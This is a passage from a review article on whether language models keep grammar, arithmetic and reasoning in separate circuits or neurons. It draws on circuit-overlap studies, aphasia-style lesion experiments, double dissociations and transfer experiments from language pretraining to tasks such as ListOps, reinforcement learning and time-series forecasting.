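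They conclude that the models have no single language network that all formal tasks use. Formal circuits resemble each other only weakly in what they can do, since a typical one recovered only about a tenth of the model's performance on a different formal task. More closely related language tasks may share more. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) reports that circuits for discourse relations, such as contrast between two statements, share connections in the lower layers with circuits for features such as negation and synonymy.

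### Arithmetic compared with grammar

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, focused on arithmetic and varied the tasks more systematically. They used Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. For most results, they defined a circuit as the 2.5% of connections with the largest estimated effects.

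The researchers gave the models arithmetic problems with three numbers, written in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") or in words ("two times one plus three"). Other tasks used the same expressions but only required converting between digits and words. The circuits for calculating in digits and in words were much more alike than the circuits for calculating an expression and converting it between digits and words. This is evidence against the circuits depending mainly on the symbols in the prompt, because calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and writing it out in words should then use similar circuits.

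Kisako and colleagues also matched a language task to an arithmetic task as closely as possible. Sentences and arithmetic expressions both have nested structure. For example, "6 + 2 * 5" contains the unit "2 * 5", and "many students study" contains the unit "many students". In the arithmetic task, the model had to give the part of an expression to calculate first, and in the language task, it had to give the main word of the smallest phrase in a three-word sentence. If models had a general circuit for nested structure, both tasks should use it.

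The cross-task results for the largest Qwen3 model include:

| Circuit found for | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Parsing an expression | Parsing a sentence | Verb agreement | Choosing a pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Parsing an expression | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
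| Parsing a sentence | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Choosing a pronoun | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

The circuit for sums in digits did nearly as well on sums in words as the circuit found for sums in words, but it was useless for verb agreement and pronouns. The two parsing circuits did poorly on each other's tasks. Kisako and colleagues conclude that language and arithmetic circuits are largely separate, and that the ability a task requires explains the similarity between circuits better than the task's vocabulary or structure does. They found broadly similar patterns with larger circuits. In Qwen3-8B, the separation became clearer when they used the smallest circuit for each task that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on that task.

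In some models, though, the connections that matter for grammar also contribute partly to arithmetic, while the most important connections for arithmetic contribute almost nothing to grammar. The verb-agreement circuit recovered 0.24 of the model's performance on sums, which is 40% of what the sums circuit recovered. In Llama 3.1, the circuit for naming categories recovered 0.34 on sums, compared with 0.58 for the sums circuit. In Gemma 2, the verb-agreement circuit recovered only 0.02 on sums.

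The sentence-parsing task is also a questionable test of grammar. Its prompt asks for "the head word of the lowest constituent", which many fluent speakers would not understand. In the table, the sentence-parsing circuit and the circuit for sums are equally useless for verb agreement. Sentence parsing has more in common with writing out expressions, since the circuit for turning digits into words reached 0.45 on it. Both tasks require the model to find something in the prompt and reproduce it in some form, which may matter more here than sentence structure. That the two parsing circuits cannot perform each other's tasks is therefore weaker evidence against a shared circuit for nested structure than it first seems.

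The main experiments scored only the first token of each answer. For "6 + 2 * 5", the model got credit for "2" without having to produce "2 * 5". When Kisako and colleagues rescored the same circuits on whole answers in Qwen3-8B, the circuits for verb agreement, pronouns and categories did worse at parsing expressions. This strengthens the evidence for separate circuits, although the researchers did not search for new circuits based on whole answers.

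### Where the two studies agree

In both studies, the circuits for most pairs of tasks overlap little, and cross-task faithfulness separates grammar from other skills better than overlap does. Hanna and colleagues compared pure arithmetic with grammar only by overlap, and only in one model. Kisako and colleagues add the cross-task faithfulness test for pure arithmetic.

The two studies differ mainly in what they conclude about language. Hanna and colleagues treat the low overlap between formal tasks as evidence against a unified language network. Kisako and colleagues describe a modular organisation by ability, but their language circuits aren't closely grouped either. In Qwen3-8B, the verb-agreement circuit reached 0.48 on pronouns, while the pronoun circuit reached only 0.22 on verb agreement and the category circuit 0.07. Arithmetic can be separate from each of these grammar skills even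 if the grammar skills are largely separate from one another.

Both studies also cover only immediate answers, so neither tests whether language helps a reasoning model through the steps it writes before answering.

### Why low overlap is weak evidence

A model may have more than one circuit for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a circuit in GPT-2 for working out who received an object, then searched again with a penalty for reusing any of its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Both were 100% accurate. For grammar questions from BLiMP, two circuits with accuracies of 96.8% and 92.6% overlapped by 5.1%.

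These overlaps are lower than the 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found between formal and functional tasks. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues used another model and searched for circuits that differed from each other. They also set the signals outside a circuit to zero instead of replacing them with corrupted ones. But if two circuits for the same grammar test can share so little, low overlap between grammar and arithmetic circuits can't establish that grammar and arithmetic are separate abilities.

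Circuits with little overlap are not necessarily independent. When Chen and colleagues removed either of the two circuits for the object task, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly the level of guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections remained. The few shared connections may have been essential, or the rest of the network may have interfered once the removed circuit no longer counteracted it.

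The components included in a circuit can depend more on the method used to find it than on the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared six tasks in five models using EAP-IG and another method of estimating importance, treating each circuit as a set of whole components. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Comparing a grammar circuit found by one method with an arithmetic circuit found by the other could therefore lead a researcher to mistake a difference between methods for a difference between skills. Hanna and colleagues and Kisako and colleagues avoid this by using EAP-IG throughout, but their results may still depend on that method.

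A model can also use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked well on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did. When a Qwen2.5 model had to recall the contents of boxes, the circuit for the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that item but only 0.27 on the eighth.

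Overlap did not predict these failures well. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither. So to interpret a grammar circuit's failure at arithmetic, researchers need to know how often a grammar circuit fails at a slightly different grammar task. Kisako and colleagues make this kind of comparison for arithmetic, and their circuit for sums written in digits also works on sums written in words. They don't make a similar comparison for verb agreement, for example by testing the circuit in another language or on a different sentence structure.

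Rai and colleagues also show that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with questions about the contents of boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama 3.1. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, which roughly matched or beat the circuits found for each task alone. But the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one found for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit for word problems could combine separate mechanisms for reading and calculation in the same way, so its faithfulness wouldn't show that the model uses one mechanism for both.

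### Shared components can do different work

High overlap can mislead too, because two tasks may use different neurons among the thousands in the same feed-forward network. In Li and Subramani's experiments, when they used EAP-IG to find circuits of whole components, switching off a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. With circuits made of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. The neuron circuits of different tasks hardly overlapped, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark.

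Many of the components that the component circuits share may be general-purpose. Li and Subramani found 17 components of a Llama 3.2 model that belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were feed-forward networks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Grammar and arithmetic could both need components like these even if the model uses different methods for each.

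Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani switched off the components that the addition circuit did not share with another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, switching off the components unique to one task's circuit reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. This supports Kisako and colleagues' finding that arithmetic depends on distinct parts of the network, using evidence from switching off components instead of measuring overlap. However, none of the six tasks tested grammar. The other five involved logic, science questions and finding information in a prompt, so the result separates addition from other skills expressed in English, but not directly from formal competence.

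### How language models do sums

A separate arithmetic circuit may use many rough rules rather than anything like the method taught at school. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models add and multiply with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of such rules held in individual neurons. For example, they classify one neuron as responding to results between 4 and 6. The tokens it promotes most strongly include "5", "05" and "005".

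Rules like this can produce exact answers when they act together. Suppose a model has to complete "47 + 35 =". One neuron makes every answer from 80 to 89 more likely, and another does the same for every answer that ends in 2. Neither neuron adds the numbers, but 82 is the only answer that both make more likely. Llama 3 can give such an answer in one step because it represents any number of up to three digits as a single token.

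Kisako and colleagues suggest that heuristics could explain why their expression-parsing circuit contributed so little to arithmetic. A person who calculates "6 + 2 * 5" first picks out "2 * 5". If the model did the same, the circuit for picking out the first step should be important for the calculation, but that circuit did no better on arithmetic than the verb-agreement circuit. The model may instead handle several terms at once or rely partly on memorised results. Alternatively, it may follow the order of operations but use other connections when prompted to name the first step.

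Later work suggests that the method a model uses depends on the kind of sum. Rai and colleagues tested five pairs of addition variants in Llama 3.1. In three pairs, the circuit found for each variant also worked on the other. In the remaining two, this was true in only one direction. For example, a circuit found on sums of three numbers also handled sums of two, but a circuit found on sums of two failed on sums of three. Longer sums therefore seem to need additional components. They also cite a 2025 study by Mamidanna and colleagues, who report that models do mental arithmetic at the last token of the problem, after bringing in information from earlier tokens.

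If models do rely on many narrow rules, arithmetic and language may use the same kind of process in different neurons. A neuron that makes answers between 80 and 89 more probable works much like one that makes plural verbs more probable, but neither helps with the other's task. This would explain why every circuit passes through the feed-forward networks while neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlap. It also fits Li and Subramani's finding that only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit recur in at least half of the examples of the same task. But they found similarly low reuse in several tasks written in English, so this variation between examples is not specific to arithmetic.

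## What happens to other skills when language parts are switched off

If a separate part of a network handles arithmetic, the model should still be able to add after losing the parts that handle grammar. Neurologists have long applied this reasoning to people with brain injuries, and AI researchers have adopted it, along with some of their tests.

### People who lose language

Neuroscientists locate a person's language network by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words. The regions that respond more to sentences lie mainly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere. These regions respond far less to music or arithmetic.

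*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of people with aphasia whose brain damage is limited to these regions. They have serious trouble with language, but their arithmetic, general reasoning and theory of mind remain largely intact. Some people with severe aphasia can also still play chess. Other parts of the brain seem to support these abilities. The multiple demand network becomes more active as a task gets harder, whether the task involves words, numbers or space, and another network responds when people think about what others believe.

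In a 2024 Nature article, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson argued that language is "primarily a tool for communication rather than thought". Evidence from aphasia supports this for adults, but Leivada and colleagues noted that it leaves open whether other skills developed separately from language.

It is also unclear whether processing meaning counts as part of language ability. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) describes evidence for another brain network, close to the language regions, that responds to meaningful sentences but not to scrambled words or grammatical sentences that make no sense.

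Mahowald and colleagues define formal competence as the set of computations that take place in the human brain's language network. If a model has equivalent parts, researchers can damage them and see which other skills survive.

### Why one lesion is not enough

Suppose a researcher damages a model in two different ways and, after each, tests it on grammar, where guessing would score 50%, and on arithmetic. The figures in this example are invented.

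| | Grammar | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 95% | 90% |
| After lesion A | 60% | 88% |
| After lesion B | 93% | 35% |

Lesion A alone is not enough to show that grammar and sums use different parts, because both could depend on one shared resource, such as the ability to track token order. If grammar needs 80% of that resource and sums need 50%, a lesion that leaves 70% will ruin grammar and spare sums, even though it damaged nothing specific to grammar.

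The shared resource can't explain lesion B, because any damage that took the resource below 50% would ruin grammar as well as the sums. Neuropsychologists call the full pattern a double dissociation.

Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that a network contains two self-contained modules, because grammar and arithmetic could share most parts of the network and each depend on a small part that the other doesn't use. If researchers try thousands of lesions, some will lower one score more than the other by chance. They need to choose a lesion using one set of questions and measure the damage on another set.

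### Finding a model's language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted the brain-imaging test to language models:

1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 made-up words.
2. Record the list of numbers that each layer passes on, and treat each position in each list as a unit. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, so it has 131,072 units.
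3. For each unit, divide the difference between its average activation on sentences and on made-up words by the standard error of that difference. This gives a *t*-value, which is high if the unit reliably responds more to sentences.
4. Call the units with the highest values the model's language network. The top 1% would be about 1,311 units in the Llama model.
5. Switch these units off, and compare the damage with that from switching off the same number of units chosen at random from the rest.

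The researchers found such units in 18 models and switched them off in ten, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. Removing 0.125% of the units, or about 164 in the Llama model, lowered scores on BLiMP, on another grammar test and on GLUE, a broader collection of language tasks. The effect was 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With 1% of its units switched off, a Mistral model continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool", but it finished the sentence correctly when the 1% was chosen at random.

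AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without its language units can't understand its input and therefore can't do any task posed in words, unlike a person with aphasia. This is plausible for word problems, but their main results include no scores for other skills after the language units are switched off. Their argument also doesn't settle what would happen to a bare calculation such as "347 × 29 =". Arithmetic might survive, because the language units responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences.

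They also tried switching off units for skills other than language. To find units for demanding reasoning, they compared models' responses to hard and easy arithmetic problems written in words. They then switched off the top 1% of units in ten models and tested the models on competition mathematics. If these units worked like the brain's multiple demand network, switching them off should have hurt performance most on the hardest questions. Only three models clearly showed this pattern. A similar search for theory-of-mind units succeeded in four models. The results therefore provide good evidence for units that matter to language, but not for a double dissociation.

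### Damage that breaks the whole model

Comparison with random units can also mislead when a model depends heavily on a few units. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Qin and colleagues in which damaging a few critical neurons reduced a model's output to repetitive noise. Suppose a network has five such units. A random 1% sample has only about a 5% chance of including any of them, but a search for units that respond strongly to sentences might find all five. Removing them would ruin the model's grammar score and probably every other score.

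Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They identified parameters important for English, Chinese and French alike and set the top 1% to zero. In a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, this raised perplexity from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The damaged model did much worse than one that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 150,000 tokens in Qwen2.5's vocabulary, which would have a perplexity of about 150,000.

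Cui and colleagues found that the lesion made it harder to decode sentence structure from the model's activations, and they argue that it selectively disrupted features tied to syntax. But a model that predicts text this badly has lost far more than syntax, so if it also failed at arithmetic, that would be weak evidence that arithmetic depends on grammar.

### Models that speak like patients

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* tries to cause more specific damage. It starts with recordings of people with and without aphasia telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. People with Broca's aphasia tend to speak in fragments, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise these types from transcripts and to distinguish them from healthy speech and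 the noise that broken models produce.

They then searched for attention heads to remove from 11 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They switched off each head alone and ranked the heads by how much this made the model's story resemble a target type of aphasia, such as Broca's. They removed heads in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above one half, then restored any that weren't needed. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, story and target. In one Llama 2 model, removing 101 heads turned a fluent Cinderella story into "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

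Across 13 pairs of lesions, those for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion. They shared 517 heads in total, three times the number expected by chance. The damage was also less specific than it appeared from the stories. On other prompts, the damaged models showed the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers.

This may partly be a limitation of lesioning. The researchers also calculated the average difference between a model's activations on transcripts from patients and from healthy speakers, then added that difference to an undamaged model's activations as it wrote. The classifier labelled 67 of 153 answers to new prompts as showing the intended type of aphasia. So the models do represent some difference between the two types, even if removing heads doesn't isolate it.

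The evidence on other skills is thin. The researchers tested the damaged models on two subjects from MMLU, global facts and world history. The median drop in the log-probability of the correct answer was 0.89 nats, which would cut a probability of 60% to about 25%. The models may have lost access to facts, or they may have had trouble reading the questions. A short test of comprehension and repetition suggests that reading suffered, since the median score fell from 8.5 to 4 out of 15. The researchers did not include tests written only in symbols, such as arithmetic or chess problems.

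In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared models and patients on single words. They gave 175 pictures to LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images, and added random noise to its weights. They checked whether it made each kind of error on the same pictures as 88 people with aphasia did.

The correlations across pictures were between 0.32 and 0.50 for six of the eight response types, including correct answers and errors of meaning such as "dog" for "cat". They were 0.11 for confusions between similar-sounding words, such as "mat" for "cat", and 0.08 for invented words unrelated to the target, neither distinguishable from zero. Yang and colleagues had predicted these two weak correlations because the model works with written tokens and has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word.

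The result fits the idea that people choose a word and assemble its sounds in separate steps. It provides no evidence about whether other skills survive a loss of language, because every test was picture naming. The noise affected between 10% and 100% of the units in a layer and didn't target language units, so it could have damaged the model's recognition of the pictures as well as its choice of words.

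Some researchers don't accept the comparison with patients. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Roll and colleagues, who gave damaged language models a text-based aphasia test and concluded that the models' errors don't really resemble clinical aphasia.

### Removing the mathematics

A double dissociation also requires a lesion that damages mathematics and spares language. Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, looked for one in five models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They scored each parameter by multiplying its absolute value by the typical strength of its input:

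importance = |*w*| × ‖*x*‖

A parameter of 0.02 with an input strength of 50 therefore scores 1.0, twice as much as a parameter of 0.5 with an input strength of 1. The researchers calculated these scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test, and again on either RACE, a reading-comprehension test, or the general-knowledge questions in MMLU. They then zeroed the parameters that ranked highest for mathematics but not for the other test.

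In a Llama 3.2 model with about a billion parameters, the researchers took the 15% of parameters in each layer that mattered most for mathematics and filtered out those that also ranked highly for reading or general knowledge. This left only 1.5% to 1.8% of the model's parameters, so most of the top parameters for mathematics also ranked highly for at least one of the other abilities. Setting the remaining parameters to zero eliminated nearly all of the model's ability to solve GSM8K math problems, while its reading and general knowledge scores fell about as much as when the researchers removed the same number of parameters at random. When they skipped the filtering and removed all the top parameters for mathematics, all three abilities collapsed.

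The mathematical parameters were spread fairly evenly through the layers. They were also stable, since two random samples of questions identified roughly 95% of the same parameters when there were at least 100 examples of each kind. Multiplying these parameters by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, improved GSM8K scores by 4–17% across the five models without harming reading or general knowledge. Scaling random parameters sometimes helped too, but less consistently.

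Difficulty writing long answers can't fully explain the lesion's effect on mathematics, because the lesion also eliminated performance on MathQA, which is multiple-choice. It may explain part of the effect on GSM8K, where the model had to write out its reasoning, whereas RACE and MMLU are multiple-choice. In an example that Christ and colleagues publish, the damaged model could no longer produce an effective chain of reasoning.

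None of the tests isolates grammar. The closest one measures how well the model predicts Wikipedia text, an ability the lesion left mostly intact. Christ and colleagues also didn't look for parameters that matter for reading but not for mathematics, so they found a dissociation in only one direction. Testing the other direction is especially important because the filtering step deliberately excludes parameters that reading needs.

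### Lesions in both directions

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test so far in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They studied six instruction-tuned models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, much larger than those in the other lesion experiments. Of their 46 tasks, eight tested language, nine tested physical reasoning, nine tested social reasoning, and 20 tested formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic, code and completing number sequences. Some of the arithmetic problems were written in symbols, such as "132 - 129 =", and some in words.

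For each task, the researchers used pairs of nearly identical questions, as in the circuit studies, to estimate how much each neuron in the feed-forward networks contributed, and selected the top 0.1%. They then disrupted those neurons and tested the model on the other 45 tasks. The average drops in accuracy were:

| Neurons disrupted | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
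| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disrupting the language neurons damaged language and left reasoning almost untouched, while disrupting the formal-reasoning neurons did roughly the reverse, a pattern called a double dissociation. The researchers chose the neurons using one task and measured the damage on others, so the result can't come simply from picking neurons that happened to lower a particular score. The models' writing fits the same pattern. They made mistakes in grammar and word forms but mostly still reasoned well when their language neurons were disrupted, and they drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences when their physical-reasoning neurons were disrupted.

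Han and colleagues disrupted each neuron by replacing its activation with its value on the other question in the pair. This could have hidden some of the damage. A neuron that helps the model read any sum will behave much the same on "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", so swapping the values will do little harm even if arithmetic depends on that neuron. But this probably doesn't explain the separation, because the researchers got similar results when they set the activations to zero or to their average.

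The language tests are narrow. Five of the eight concern agreement, and three of those test versions of the same rule, which matches words such as "this" and "these" to the nouns that follow. It isn't surprising that neurons for one version matter for the others, so the 20.4% may overstate how unified language is inside the models. The small effect on other kinds of task doesn't have this problem, but it shows only that reasoning can do without the neurons for these particular points of grammar, which aren't needed to understand most stories.

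Han and colleagues' results differ so much from the breakdown that AlKhamissi and colleagues describe partly because the two studies chose units differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with made-up words, which finds units that distinguish English from gibberish, including many that a model needs to read at all. Han and colleagues compared one grammatical form with another, which comes closer to isolating formal competence. The percentage of units they removed was also a tenth of that in AlKhamissi and colleagues' largest lesion, and the units came from a different part of the network. So a model can apparently lose some of its grammar and still calculate, but it may not be able to answer questions written in English after losing its basic ability to process English.

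How finely these skills separate may also depend on a model's scale or ability. GPT-2, which did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks, showed only a broad division between language and everything else, without separate groups for the three kinds of reasoning. But GPT-2 differs from the six larger models in age, size and training, so we can't tell from this comparison when the finer separation develops or which of these differences causes it.

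### Building the separation in

Han and colleagues suggest that skills separate during training because they would otherwise interfere with each other. Near the end of a detective novel, for example, predicting the next word well may depend on logic, a suspect's motives, whether a bullet could have come through a window, and grammar. If the same neurons carried all of this at once, the signals could get mixed up. An adjustment during training that improved arithmetic might also damage grammar if both relied on the same neurons.

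If interference seriously limits ordinary models, a model built to separate language from other skills should perform better. Many developers already use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few sub-networks, or experts. They do this mainly for efficiency, because fewer parameters are active at a time, and the basic design doesn't assign one expert to language and another to logic.

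In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues instead encouraged experts to specialise in the way the brain's networks do. According to Han and colleagues, this preserved reasoning performance and made the models easier to interpret and steer. This is evidence that a model can keep language and reasoning further apart without losing ability, but not that separation makes it reason better. Ordinary training may already separate the skills enough to prevent most of the interference, which could explain why performance was preserved rather than improved. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without specialised experts, and checking whether the specialised ones lose less grammar when they learn more arithmetic.

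## Whether training on one kind of data improves the other

Lesions show what a finished model depends on, but not what it needed in order to learn. To study learning, researchers run transfer experiments, in which they train a network on one kind of data, continue training it on another, and compare it with a network that skipped the first stage. They can test whether the first stage caused the difference because they choose how each network is trained, which they don't do when they compare finished models.

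Chess-GPT learned chess without any language. Transfer experiments test whether language data would have helped, and whether other data can help a network learn language.

### What the comparison has to rule out

The simplest control is a random start: a network with the same design, trained on the same data for the second task, but starting from random parameters instead of pretrained ones. If the pretrained network does better, pretraining helped, but not necessarily because the data was language. Suppose, with invented scores, that a researcher pretrains four identical networks in different ways and then trains them all on chess puzzles.

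| First stage | Puzzles solved afterwards |
|---|---|
| None (random start) | 40% |
| Random symbols | 46% |
| English with the words shuffled | 49% |
| English | 52% |

Training on English improved the score by 12 points, but training on random symbols improved it by six. Shuffled English, which keeps the vocabulary and word frequencies of English, improved it by nine. Only the remaining three points depend on word order and so could reflect grammar.

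A network trained on English and then on chess has also used more computation than one trained only on chess. Giving the second network extra chess training shows whether English helped more than additional chess would have. The two networks may also need different learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the parameters. A rate that suits only one of them can make the English training look helpful when it isn't.

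### Frozen language models

In an early experiment without such tuning, *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze GPT-2's attention and feed-forward layers so that further training couldn't change them. (This is not the Lu who studied in-context learning.) They trained only new input and output layers and a few small sets of parameters, together about 0.1% of the network. They tested it on seven tasks without language, including recalling strings of bits, recognising images and classifying proteins. Another task, ListOps, was to evaluate nested expressions such as "[MAX 4 3 [MIN 2 3] 1 0]", where the answer is 4.

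The frozen GPT-2 scored 38.4% on ListOps, about the same as the 38% that others had reported for a network trained entirely on the task. Lu and colleagues concluded that attention layers trained on language may be useful for computation in general. They also froze networks with other starting parameters:

| Frozen parameters | ListOps | Images (CIFAR-10) | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on English (GPT-2) | 38.4% | 68.2% | 12.7% |
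| Trained on images | 37.4% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| Trained to recall bits | 35.4% | 62.6% | 7.8% |
| Random, matched to GPT-2's statistics | 37.4% | 56.5% | 11.0% |
| Ordinary random start | 34.3% | 61.7% | 9.3% |

Training on English beat the ordinary random start on all three tasks. For the matched random start, the researchers drew parameters with the same average and spread in each layer as GPT-2's. These parameters kept nothing else from GPT-2's training, yet they gave 3.1 of the 4.1 points that GPT-2 had gained on ListOps. Training on images did as well as the matched start. ListOps, the task in the table closest to arithmetic, shows little sign of a benefit specific to language. The protein task gives better evidence of one, because training on images or bits did worse there than a random start.

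*Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* (Rothermel, Li and colleagues, 2021) then showed that the comparison with full training depended on the learning rate. Lu and colleagues had used a single rate for nearly every task. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from one millionth to one hundredth on four of the tasks. They also fixed software that cut ListOps problems off at 512 tokens and dropped the closing brackets, which had made the long problems impossible to solve.

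With these corrections, the frozen GPT-2 reached 46.1% on ListOps, but a fully trained network that started from random parameters reached 57.6%. Training all of GPT-2's parameters gave 56.3%, so pretraining on English didn't help. The two fully trained networks also tied on CIFAR-10, at about 78%. But on a harder version of CIFAR-10, in which the network reads a grey image one pixel at a time, pretraining on English raised accuracy from 62.0% to 67.8%.

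Pretraining on English therefore helped with ListOps only when the researchers froze the network. A network that could change all its parameters learned the task as well without that pretraining.

### Wikipedia and random numbers

*Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Reid, Yamada and Gu, 2022) tested transfer to a task even further from language. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns to act from recordings of earlier attempts. The paper built on the Decision Transformer, which turns each recording into a sequence of situations, actions and the reward still to come, and learns to predict the next action. To make it act well, a user specifies a high reward and lets it continue the sequence.

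Researchers pretrained a three-layer network on more than 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, then trained it to control simulated walking and hopping bodies. It averaged 78.3 on a scale where an expert scores 100, compared with 74.7 for the ordinary Decision Transformer, and trained in 36 to 48 minutes instead of about three hours. GPT-2 averaged 80.1, while a network similar to the small one but pretrained on images scored only 3.7.

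The image network never trained successfully on the new task, so its failure shows only that some pretraining is harmful, not that language is special. Reid and colleagues also added training objectives that made the new inputs resemble word representations, so their comparison with the ordinary Decision Transformer did not isolate the effect of pretraining.

*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added the missing control by replacing Wikipedia with sequences from a Markov chain, in which each token depends only on the one before it. The chain had 100 possible tokens and randomly chosen probabilities, with no connection to language or movement. Average scores over 12 sets of recordings, with 20 training runs for each, were 67.7 with no pretraining, 69.9 with Wikipedia and 73.6 with the Markov chain. The synthetic pretraining used 3% as much computation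 as the Wikipedia pretraining.

Making each token depend on the previous five instead of one didn't improve the result. Even training first on tokens drawn independently, with all 100 equally likely, helped more than training first on Wikipedia. Such a sequence has no pattern to learn, so the benefit can't have come from knowledge of how sequences work. More likely, the first stage moved the parameters into a range from which they were easier to train, as with the matched random parameters on ListOps.

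### Forecasting number series

Forecasting is a better test of a non-language capability, because a language model can attempt it without further training. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote series of measurements as strings of digits and had models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 continue them. The forecasts were about as good as those of purpose-built models trained on the data, and sometimes better.

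Gruver and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' bias toward simple and repetitive continuations, which suits series with regular seasons. A model could learn that bias from prose, but also from tables, code or lists of numbers. Larger models generally forecast better, but GPT-4 could do worse than GPT-3 because it split numbers into tokens differently and its uncertainty estimates were less accurate. The researchers think training on human preferences probably caused the second problem, and neither explanation involves worse language ability.

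In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested three popular systems that contain a language model and are then trained on the series to be forecast. They removed the language model from each system, or replaced it with a single attention layer or one small transformer block, and compared these simpler versions with the original on 13 datasets, using two measures of error. At least one simpler version beat the original in all 26 comparisons for Time-LLM, 22 of 26 for CALF and 19 of 26 for OneFitsAll.

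The full systems were also much larger and slower to train. On weather data, Time-LLM had about 6.6 billion parameters and took 3,003 minutes to train, while the simpler versions averaged 245,000 parameters and about two minutes. The language models were also not clearly useful when only 10% of the training data was used, where prior knowledge should help most.

Tan and colleagues then tested pretraining itself by starting CALF's language model from random parameters. This version had a lower error than the pretrained one in nine of 16 comparisons. The conditions were unequal, however, because the pretrained model kept its original parameters fixed and trained only small additions, while all of the random model's parameters could change. When the researchers trained neither language model further, the pretrained version had the lower error in 14 of 16 comparisons, though by about 3% at most.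 In Lu and Rothermel's experiments, the advantage for language also disappeared once the other network could learn freely.

These results count against the idea that language ability is important for good forecasts, but they don't refute Gruver's. A model may forecast a series it has never trained on well from a prompt, yet add nothing to a system that has thousands of examples to learn from.

### The replies to Tan

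Later studies found more benefit from pretraining. *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up* (2025) found that models that started with language parameters had lower forecasting error than models that started with random ones, and in some cases the random models stopped improving before they caught up. But the instruction-tuned Flan-T5 forecast worse throughout training than the version that was only pretrained, even though Flan-T5 is better at language tasks. For the first 6 million tokens, it also forecast worse than a model with a random start.

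Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, argue that Tan's tests were too small and too similar to the training data. They trained systems built around GPT-2 on 55 datasets together and held back seven others for testing. The full collection contained more than 8 billion observations. They then repeated the training with random parameters in place of GPT-2's, and again with no language model.

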